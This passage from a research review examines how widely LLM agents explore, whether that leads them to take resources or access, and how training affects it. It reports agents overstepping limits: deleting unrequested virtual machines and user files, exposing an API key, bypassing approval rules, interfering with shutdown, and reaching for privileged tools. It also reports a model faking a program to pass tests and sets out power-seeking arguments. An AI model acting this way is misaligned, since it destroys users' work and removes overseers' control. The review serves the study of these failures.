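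The prey choice model also predicts, as simple persistence does not, that a forager with plenty of good food will ignore poor food, however common it is. Researchers could test this by putting an authorised copy of the missing file in the user's backup folder and varying the number of unauthorised routes to the data from one to five. If the copy is easy to find, an agent that ranks its sources should use the copy however many other routes there are. An agent that tries whatever it comes across should take unauthorised routes more often when there are five than when there is one.

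Researchers could use the method that Zhang and colleagues used with the failing library to detect when an agent wrongly guesses that it has permission. Before each action, they would ask a copy of the agent whether the user would allow it. If the copy answers no and the agent acts anyway, the agent hasn't misjudged the scope. If the copy wrongly answers yes, stating the limit in the prompt should prevent most of the violations. A foraging model with no term for permission predicts that stating the limit would have no effect.

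The meltdown runs leave this open. A "permission denied" message is a fairly clear sign of a limit, and agents melted down in 80 percent of the runs that contained one. But the user had asked for the file, which an agent could take as permission to get it somehow. In one run, the user wanted a value from a protected file. Without opening the file, the agent listed its environment settings, which happened to contain the value, and exposed the researchers' OpenAI key in doing so.

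### The GPT-5.6 virtual machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new family of models, describes a case from internal use. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the report. When the model didn't find those names in one namespace (a named section of the system), it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

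As in the meltdown runs, the agent met an ordinary obstacle and responded with a harmful action. But the case fits the idea of a widening diet poorly, because a less profitable mussel still feeds a crab, while deleting the wrong machine does nothing for the user. Substituting other machines makes sense only if the model misread the scope of the task as "clear three machines" rather than "delete these three". More exploration might have been safer here, since the machines could have been in another namespace and looking for them would have changed nothing.

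OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work to both alternatives to scarcity, namely overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating actions as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited them. It suspects that the increase over GPT-5.5 comes partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and it observed stronger effects when the system prompt emphasised persistence. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the two causes, so its explanation is an informed suspicion.

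OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by having each continue the same internal coding sessions from a fixed point, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low and that it has never seen the model reach level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

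Both models started from the same points, so the difference can't be due to users giving GPT-5.6 Sol harder work. But OpenAI doesn't compare sessions with an obstacle to sessions without one, so the result doesn't show that obstacles caused the increase. OpenAI also cautions that internal use differs from customer use. A low average rate can also hide runs with several violations. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs (*Incident Report*).

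Complaints after the release suggest that agents can cause harm without first meeting an obstacle. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports three developers' accounts of lost data. One of them, Joey Kudish, said that the model finished his task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong file path to a second agent, which began deleting files from his home directory. Three anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but in Kudish's account no source had failed.

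Overreach after an obstacle doesn't have to grow with capability either. Jha and colleagues found that five of their 13 behaviours became more common with each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and with each increase in size within the GPT-5.4 family. All five involved searching, reading outside the task or getting round a barrier. But in OpenAI's own tests, the trend reversed with its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

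OpenAI also tested both models on hard or impossible tasks, which are closer to the situation in the meltdown experiment. Without the safeguards in the customer versions, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This result may overstate the improvement. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognising evaluations, which limits what its alignment results show, and the reduction in the simulated coding tasks was only about half.

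### Why some agents stay and others range

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents mostly kept querying a library that had stopped helping, but the settings differ in at least three ways. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested small open models and gave them eight actions and, in the main version, no source besides the library. Jha and colleagues mostly tested large commercial models, which could run much longer and search a whole computer or the web.

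The number of alternatives probably matters a lot. When they had a backup, two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested usually stopped using a broken search tool quickly, but Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept using it. Llama's decisions to stop began to follow the evidence only when the harness disabled the broken tool after the model had judged five of its results useless.

The failures also looked different to the agents. The broken library kept returning paragraphs as if it were working, whereas a "page not found" message shows that the source is gone. An explicit message may prompt an agent to leave sooner, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of failure.

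An agent can both repeat the same action and explore more widely. The agent that emailed a site's owner first reloaded the same page again and again. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also reports both patterns among the failures of coding assistants, describing one agent caught in a loop of file-read errors and another that made unauthorised changes while migrating a service.

A single tendency to avoid finishing without a result could produce both patterns. An agent with one tool would repeat its queries, and an agent with a whole file system would open more and more files. Researchers could test this idea by giving the same models one failing source, then adding other sources one at a time. Throughout the test, the agents should have an action for reporting failure, which Zhang and colleagues' agents lacked. If the idea is right, the agents that repeat the most queries with one source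 should also explore the most widely when they have many, and both habits should weaken when the prompt says that reporting failure is acceptable.

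## Does wider exploration lead agents to acquire resources and access?

An agent fixing a broken sales report opens a configuration file and finds an administrator's password. So far it has only come across a resource. If it logs in with the password because the report won't load otherwise, it is taking access that the task seems to need. If the report already works and the agent saves the password in its notes in case it is useful later, it is stockpiling.

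An agent that explores more widely will come across more resources, but it may or may not take more of what it finds. Stockpiling is the behaviour that AI risk theorists worry about most.

### Why many goals favour gaining resources

Money, computing power and access to accounts are useful for almost any purpose. Agents with very different final goals might therefore all try to gain them, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out how this idea leads to a warning about advanced AI. In outline, the argument runs:

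1. A capable agent does whatever best serves its final goals.
2. Power, which includes resources, helps with most possible final goals.
3. Agents with most possible final goals will therefore tend to seek power.
4. Developers can't be very confident, before they release an agent, that training has removed this tendency. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and instilling particular goals may be hard.
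5. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power would endanger humanity.

Tarsney defends only the claim that most goals favour power, and only in part. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes. He models ignorance of an agent's goals by assuming that it gets them at random, with every outcome equally likely to be its favourite.

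Suppose such an agent can bring about either of two outcomes, and administrator rights would add a third. If no two outcomes tie, the new one is its favourite with probability 1/3, and it then takes the rights. Otherwise the rights make no difference to it, so it tosses a coin. The chance that it takes them is

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Tarsney proves that, in general, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a strictly wider range of options. But in this example, if taking the rights requires even a little effort, indifferent agents decline, and the chance falls to 1/3 at most. Almost every agent would choose a resource that improves its prospects whatever its goals, as extra money might, even if it had to give something up to get it.

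The same argument applies to information, because free information never narrows an agent's options; the agent can always ignore it. The argument therefore gives an agent reason both to read widely and to gather resources, so the two could occur together without either causing the other.

The framework can't always rank two positions by power. Suppose four outcomes are possible. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the others at 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, because it is certain to be satisfied there and has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting which position an agent is likely to choose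 therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney concludes that the argument is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is less useful for agents with many competitors, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An agent with shell access and a bug to fix is much closer to the second case. Its user has also told it what to achieve, so an argument that assumes we know nothing about its goals isn't the best guide to what it will do.

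Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual argument conflates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument holds only if agents care so little about such things that they would accept catastrophe in exchange for power.

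Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to dislike power-seeking in itself than to be attracted to it, so agents may still lean toward power on balance. Thorstad's best answer is that training doesn't assign values at random. Suppose a person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the person's values among these options would favour one of the crimes, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how likely the person is to commit one. Thorstad makes this argument against an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, but it works equally well against Tarsney's use of random goals.

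Thorstad seems right that these arguments don't establish a danger to humanity. His objection is much weaker against small acquisitions, since an agent doesn't need extreme values to keep a password or borrow another team's budget. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and he gives some weight to its refusal, which it justified with good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it gets stuck on a task.

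### Taking what the task needs

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents break rules for such practical reasons. They built seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In two, the shortcut was to take a resource, either credits from another team's budget or a more privileged account for submitting a computing job. Shortcuts in the others included moving funds into a restricted reserve to pass an audit, overriding a maintenance pause and interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

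Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions differed in whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it helped with the task and whether the official route worked. The last two counts below are derived from the published differences.

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut |
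|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Open | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Allowed and useful | Open | 17 of 210 |
| Allowed but useless for the task | Open | 1 of 210 |

The agents almost never took resources that the task didn't call for, even when they were allowed to. An agent that wanted resources for their general usefulness would have had a reason to take them anyway. Telling the agents that success was critical also made no difference, so their choice depended on whether the shortcut would complete the task.

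The budget task shows the same thing in a single run. The official measures left the team 500 credits short, and moving credits from another team required the finance department's approval. GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500 credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke the approval rule, but an agent stockpiling credits would have had a reason to take more than 500.

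This is good evidence about short tasks but weaker evidence about agents in general, because these agents had no later work in which they could have used spare credits. The budget task and two tasks about overriding controls produced 73 of the 86 cases, so at most 13 involved the privileged account.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked what agents did before taking a shortcut in 83 cases where the record supported the automatic label. Agents had tried the official route first in 74 cases and had opened a policy or another document setting out the limits in 69. So some exploration usually came first, and most of these agents broke a rule after opening the document that contained it. But the researchers didn't measure breadth or report a matching count for runs without a shortcut, and a careful agent would read the policy too. The figures therefore can't show that reading more made a shortcut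 more likely.

### Power-seeking in longer runs

If agents stockpile resources or access, they should be more likely to do it when they expect more work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave agents that expectation by showing them the names of the tasks still to come. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer and worked through ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The prompt came with or without a threat to terminate the agent if it passed too few tests, and with or without a warning that people would review its approach for shortcuts. Each model completed ten runs under each of the four combinations, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

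Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. Using a language model as judge, they found it in 1.82 percent of tasks. They also scored five kinds of behaviour separately. Unauthorised changes to the environment were the most common, at 2.38 percent, followed by resource acquisition at 0.87 percent. The first figure exceeds the overall rate, presumably because each kind had its own judge. Threatening termination did not raise the overall rate, which was 1.0 percent with the threat alone and 2.0 percent in the plain version.

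Human checkers rejected 11 of the judge's 51 flags, leaving 40 flagged tasks, or 1.4 percent. They agreed with the judge on every unflagged task they sampled, and the researchers assumed that the rest were harmless too. When the prompt told an agent to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 of those runs, so it can recognise blatant cases. Its results are less informative about access, because the researchers told the judges not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice.

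Some of the behavior the judge flagged may have been confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.56 percent. After finishing a task, it often started the next one on the list before anyone assigned it, guessing what to do from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues regard this as a failure of ability rather than a strategy. An agent that mistakes a to-do list for permission may access many things without aiming to acquire them.

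The closest result to a test of breadth compares tasks of different lengths. Power-seeking occurred in 1.0 percent of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20. Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to seek power, which could explain much of this gap. If the short tasks typically took 3 turns and the long ones 18, a constant risk per turn would raise the rate from 1.0 to about 6 percent.

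The relationship held when Azarm and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so it doesn't exist only because some tasks are both long and tempting. But within individual models, it was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and confusion may explain it for Gemini. The researchers treat turns as a measure of difficulty, and a long run doesn't necessarily involve broad exploration.

The category of resource acquisition also partly overlaps with broad exploration, because it includes scanning the network and collecting unnecessary data. An agent that explores too widely can therefore count as acquiring resources even if it has gained no new access.

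One model in the experiment, Grok 4 Fast, explored very little. It usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns, and none of its 1,576 commands touched the folder that held the tests. Its confirmed rate of power-seeking was zero, and it almost never cheated on the tests. GPT-5 mini opened a test file to find out what it checked, then built a fake program that would pass. Reading the file made that cheat possible, but giving up early also removed much of the pressure on Grok to cheat. Grok completed at most 43 percent of its tasks, compared with up to 75 percent for GPT-5.2.

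### Stronger tools after a failure

Agents can also use more power than they need without searching for it, because developers often give them tools of very different strength. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Each scenario has a simple request and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and the other three have broader access or bypass safeguards. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call works. The stronger tools always work.

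In one scenario, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called the ordinary enrolment tool, which returned an error and a request to try again. The agent immediately switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks, although two other ordinary tools were available.

Six of the 11 models in the main comparison used a stronger tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios while an ordinary one remained untried. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. For nine of the 11 models, the least common type of excess was choosing a tool that affected more people or systems than the task called for. The models were usually more likely to choose tools that would get them past an obstacle, either through administrator rights or by skipping approval.

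Unlike the other experiments, Yang and colleagues' experiment measures breadth before acquisition, by counting how many different ordinary tools an agent tried before it first used a stronger one. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in 5 of the 544 scenarios, after one ordinary tool in 13, and after two in 35. Among runs still in progress at each stage, the risk of using a stronger tool next rose from 0.9 percent at the first choice to at least 2.4 percent after one ordinary tool and at least 6.7 percent after two.

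That looks like the predicted link, but breadth and failure can't be separated here. Every ordinary tool fails the first time, so an agent that has tried two of them has also seen two failures. Researchers could separate the two by comparing agents that have seen one tool fail twice with agents that have seen two tools fail once each.

Tool failure clearly affects whether agents use stronger tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the scenarios and added a version in which every tool worked immediately. In that version, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 56.6 percent when ordinary tools failed and others remained untried. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 6.1 and 63.4 percent.

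Parkinson and colleagues also found that the original measure misses a lot, because it stops counting once the agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though calling any of them again would have worked. The table shows how runs ended when ordinary tools failed the first time. The third column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Stronger tool before trying all ordinary ones | Stronger tool only after trying them all | Finished with ordinary tools | Not finished |
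|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 13.8% | 6.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 69.3% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 10.3% | 50.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 80.1% |

When every use of a stronger tool is counted, Kimi K2.5 does worse than Qwen3.5-397B, at 87 percent against 77 percent, although the original measure makes it look more than twice as careful. Kimi mostly tried all the ordinary tools once and then used a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also usually tried all three ordinary tools the benchmark offered, but it then stopped and reported the failures, and rarely used a stronger tool. Trying more tools therefore doesn't by itself lead every model to use a stronger one.

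The researchers also unintentionally changed how many tools agents tried when they labelled each tool with its level of privilege. With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool early 19.3 points less often, but used one late 15.1 points more often. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels tried one ordinary tool and then a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools and then the same stronger one. When the prompt also included an instruction to retry at the same level of privilege, the agent called the first tool again, which worked. For this agent, a wider search only postponed the use of a stronger tool, while the narrowest search avoided it.

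These agents already had permission to call all six tools. They used more power than they needed, which is different from gaining new power. Nobody tested whether they kept any of that power for later.

### Gathering in simulated worlds

Agents in a simulated world can gather a resource without being assigned a task. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* placed agents in a world inspired by *Sugarscape*, a classic simulation in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid. The agents often made long moves, much as animals alternate between searching a rich area closely and travelling to another. They spent energy whether they moved, stayed put or reproduced. In one experiment, most GPT-4o mini agents reproduced soon after reaching the 150 units of energy required, but a sizeable minority built up much larger reserves first.

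Once they had plenty of resources, GPT-4.1 mini settled inside the rich areas, while GPT-4o kept moving around the whole grid. In a separate test, two agents with little energy stood side by side in a world with no food, and each could kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 mini in none.

Two models are too few to establish that wider explorers collect resources more aggressively. The comparison is also between two different experiments, and exploring could not have led to the attacks, because the agents started next to each other with nothing to find. Telling the agents in one added sentence that the world was a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 percent. Every rate in the test is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. The standard prompt also told agents that they would die without energy and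 could kill others to get it, so the test shows how they use an option they were told about, but not whether they would look for one.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both since replaced, on simple control problems that lasted 100 steps and had no space to explore. In one, the agent had to keep a quantity, such as a body's food level, near a target. It earned a point for each unit it consumed, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. At 20 units above the target, an agent that consumed another 5 would gain 5 points and lose about 200.

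The agents often did well for tens of steps, then began pushing a quantity far beyond its target, sometimes by increasing amounts. With two quantities to balance, they tended to maximise one and neglect the other. This resembles stockpiling, but it lowered the agents' scores, so it isn't the rational pursuit of useful resources that Tarsney analyses. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions. That would also explain why GPT-4o mini fell into needless cycles and took too little when managing a renewable resource. If they are right, runaway accumulation can come from repetition rather than wide exploration.

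### Exposure, need and inclination

How often an agent takes a resource depends on how often it finds one and how often it takes one it has found, as with the answers that Engländer and colleagues planted. Breadth affects how often it finds one. The example below uses invented rates. Suppose 2 percent of the files on a drive, scattered at random, contain a usable password. An agent that finds at least one password takes one 5 percent of the time if its task is going well and 50 percent of the time if the task is blocked.

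| | Agent opens 10 files | Agent opens 40 files |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a password | 18% | 55% |
| Takes one, task going well | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Takes one, task blocked | 9.1% | 28% |

The agent that opens more files takes passwords three times as often, although it is no more likely to take one it has found. A blocked agent that opens only 10 files still takes passwords more often than an unblocked agent that opens 40. A study that recorded only how widely agents explored and what they acquired could therefore find a strong link between the two. That link could come entirely from agents finding more passwords when they open more files, or from obstacles that made them both explore more widely and take more.

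None of these experiments isolates how breadth affects what an agent does with a resource it has already found. The better-controlled evidence suggests that need drives acquisition. Agents took forbidden shortcuts much more often when the official route was blocked, and they took stronger tools much more often when the ordinary ones failed. Clear stockpiling by agents doing realistic work is rare in these experiments, though most of them gave agents little reason to save anything for later. It is too early to say whether a wide search is a sign that an agent wants power.

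Some of the missing analysis could be done with existing data. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have published the records of their runs, so anyone could count the distinct files each agent opened before it found the shortcut. They could then compare agents that had opened many files with agents that had opened few, among those that found the same shortcut in the same version of a task. These agents would have had roughly equal exposure to the shortcut and need for it, so any remaining difference in how often they used it would be the first direct evidence on their inclination to do so.

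## Which kinds of training widen or narrow exploration?

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, so what the reward counts affects how widely an agent learns to search. The simplest reward counts only success,

R = Z,

where Z is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. Under this reward, an extra touch that might help costs the agent nothing. A developer can charge a price c for each of the n calls in a run,

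R = Z − c × n,

and can also subtract a penalty λ for each of the v out-of-scope actions,

R = Z − c × n − λ × v.

In a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below. The table shows four invented runs of a bug-fixing task, with c = 0.01 and λ = 1. The last three columns give each run's reward minus the group's average. (GRPO also divides this by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the order.)

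| Run | Calls | Out-of-scope actions | Success only | With call cost | With call cost and scope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code and fixes the bug | 20 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.47 |
| Reads the code and the manual, and fixes the bug | 30 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.37 |
| Logs in with a stray password and copies a fix | 8 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.34 | −0.41 |
| Gives up | 10 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.68 | −0.43 |

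If only success counts, training reinforces the login as strongly as the legitimate reading. The per-call penalty makes this worse in this case, because the login is a shortcut and the shortest successful run now gets the most reinforcement. If the out-of-scope run had been the longest, the same penalty would have discouraged it, but only because of its length, since the penalty applies equally to dangerous and harmless calls.

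The scope penalty does distinguish them if the grader notices the violation. In this example, a login gets +0.34 if the grader misses it and −0.41 if the grader catches it. Training therefore discourages logins on average only if the grader catches more than about 45 percent of them. Graders will catch some kinds of violation more often than others, so a penalty could eliminate the obvious ones and leave the rest.

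### Rewarding success alone

*Look Before You Leap* found that rewarding only task success produced agents that search narrowly, even though this reward does not penalize extra touches. It placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and told them to explore for up to 100 steps, with no task to complete. Coverage is the share of preset checkpoints that an agent found. The table averages the results over the three worlds.

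| Model | Steps taken | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on task success | 9 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task success | 31 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% |

Training on task success reduced coverage in both small models. Qwen2.5-7B covered less mainly because it stopped much sooner. Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps in the household after training but found slightly fewer checkpoints, so it must have used its steps less efficiently.

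A likely reason is that training neither penalized nor rewarded extra touches. It reinforced whatever routes had completed familiar tasks and gave the agent no reason to keep looking around. But unlike training, the test had no task, so the agents may have become worse at exploring on request without exploring any less while working on tasks. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always leave a model with poor coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 had by far the highest coverage, although Anthropic hasn't published enough about its training to explain why.

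The study then rewarded coverage directly, using the share of checkpoints found as the reward in exploration runs and success as the reward in task runs. The main version used five task runs for every exploration run. The table shows average success rates when agents started a task immediately and when they first explored the environment and wrote a summary of it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: immediately | Exploring first | Qwen3-4B: immediately | Exploring first |
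|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task success only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on coverage alone raised success on tasks that were not part of the reward, probably because the agents learned how to act in these worlds. Adding coverage to task training raised success by a further 2.5 to 3.3 points, even when agents started the task without exploring first. Exploring first helped only the models trained on coverage. Poor notes seem to have distracted the others.

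The mixed training also made agents less repetitive when they failed. In failed runs, agents trained only on task success repeated an action 63.4 percent of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with the mixed training repeated an action 24.9 percent of the time and recovered from errors 20.1 percent of the time. The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, because the agents with mixed training failed on fewer tasks, which were probably harder.

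None of the worlds contained anything private, so these results don't show whether coverage training leads to more side effects. In a company's file system, the agent would learn to seek out whatever was on the checkpoint list. If the list included every folder, training would reward the agent for opening colleagues' mailboxes. A developer could remove that reward by leaving those folders off the list, but would also need a scope penalty to discourage the agent from opening them.

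Narrow training can also change what an agent does with its discoveries. Engländer and colleagues found that an agent trained only on AppWorld used solutions planted in that environment less often than an agent trained on varied tasks.

### What training on bandits teaches

Bandits reward exploration more directly, because a player can't collect the best arm's payouts without trying it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models, which are small and now old, in games of 50 rounds. With ten arms, the smallest model tried only 40 percent of them and the larger two tried 65 percent. The models tried almost no new arms after the tenth round.

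Reinforcement learning on the payouts raised the smallest model's coverage by about 12 percentage points. Coverage fell during the first third of training and rose later, so stopping early would have produced a narrower model. Giving the model an extra point for each arm it hadn't yet tried raised coverage from 50 to 70 percent and lowered regret. In a file system, the same bonus would reward an agent for every new file it opened, whatever the file contained.

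The largest model often failed to explore even when it knew how. When Schmied and colleagues asked it to calculate the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule before choosing, it identified the correct arm 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21 percent of the time and the best of the arms it had already tried 58 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning therefore widened exploration in the bandit games and narrowed it in the text worlds. The difference probably comes from which behavior was rewarded. Trying a new arm could raise the score in the same game, whereas agents in the text worlds could succeed by repeating routes that had worked on similar tasks. The studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

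Even on bandits, a trained model can earn more without becoming a more reliable explorer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy worked examples of UCB calculations. For reinforcement learning, the researchers tried three rewards:

- The payout itself, which is noisy because a good arm sometimes pays badly.
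- A score based on regret, (μ_a − μ_min) / (μ* − μ_min), where μ_a is the chosen arm's true average payout, and μ_min and μ* are the worst and best arms' averages.
- One point whenever the model chose the arm that UCB would have chosen.

For example, if three arms have true averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, choosing the middle one always earns a regret-based reward of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, whatever it pays out. This reduces the noise that slows learning.

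The models trained on games of 50 rounds and then played 64 test games of 300 rounds, with five arms each. The last column below shows how often a player never chose the best arm again after round 150.

| Player | Chose the best arm | Chose the highest average so far | Abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
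| Rewarded for payouts | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for low regret | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Always greedy | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training made the model choose the best arm more often, but also made it greedier. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, partly because it kept choosing poor arms throughout. The trained models abandoned the best arm in three to six of the 64 games, while UCB did so in three. These counts suggest that training introduced a new kind of failure, but they are too small to show that the trained models abandon the best arm more often than UCB.

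The model that learned to match UCB outperformed its teacher by becoming greedier. Late in a game, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the highest average, so a model can earn most of the reward by doing the same. Chen and colleagues found that in 98 percent of its explanations this model used a formula in which an arm's bonus depends only on N, the number of times the player has tried that arm:

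average + C × √(ln(N + 1) / N).

In the UCB rule, the bonus contains ln t, so it grows while an arm goes untried. Suppose C is 0.5, as in the study, and one arm has averaged 0.2 over two tries while another has averaged 0.9 over about 250. By round 300, the first arm's UCB total is 0.2 + 0.84 = 1.04, compared with 0.98 for the second, so UCB tries the first arm again. Under the model's formula, the first arm's total stays at 0.2 + 0.37 = 0.57 however long it goes untried. The model often miscalculated and didn't follow the formula strictly, but the formula matched its choices better than UCB did.

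Supervised fine-tuning copied UCB more faithfully than training with a reward for matching UCB, but it transferred less reliably. A model fine-tuned on games with wins and losses made arithmetic errors when tested on games with negative payouts, then made choices that didn't follow from its own calculations. The model trained with the reward handled the change better. This is a reason to prefer a reward over copied examples when training an agent to search unfamiliar systems, although a bandit is a very simple test of transfer.

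### Training against destructive actions

Developers can also train against specific harms without changing how broadly a model explores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model if it did not undo them. This resembles applying the penalty λ to a single kind of violation. The grader's catch rate should be high, because the simulated user's edits are known exactly.

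OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares how well four models avoid destructive actions. It also reports a harder test in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long run while leaving the user's work alone. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Long run: undoes its own changes perfectly | Long run: keeps the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
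| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than its predecessor on avoiding destructive actions, which is consistent with the training having worked. But OpenAI doesn't compare the same model with and without the training, and the two models also differed in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole gain.

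The improvement transferred poorly to long runs. GPT-5.3-Codex had been trained to protect users' edits, yet on long runs it kept the user's work even less often than GPT-5.2-Codex. An agent asked to clean up at the end of a long job must separate its own changes from the user's, which is harder than protecting an edit when nobody has asked for a cleanup. OpenAI later trained agents on that harder problem too, and GPT-5.5 undid its own changes perfectly about half the time on a test that OpenAI designed to be challenging.

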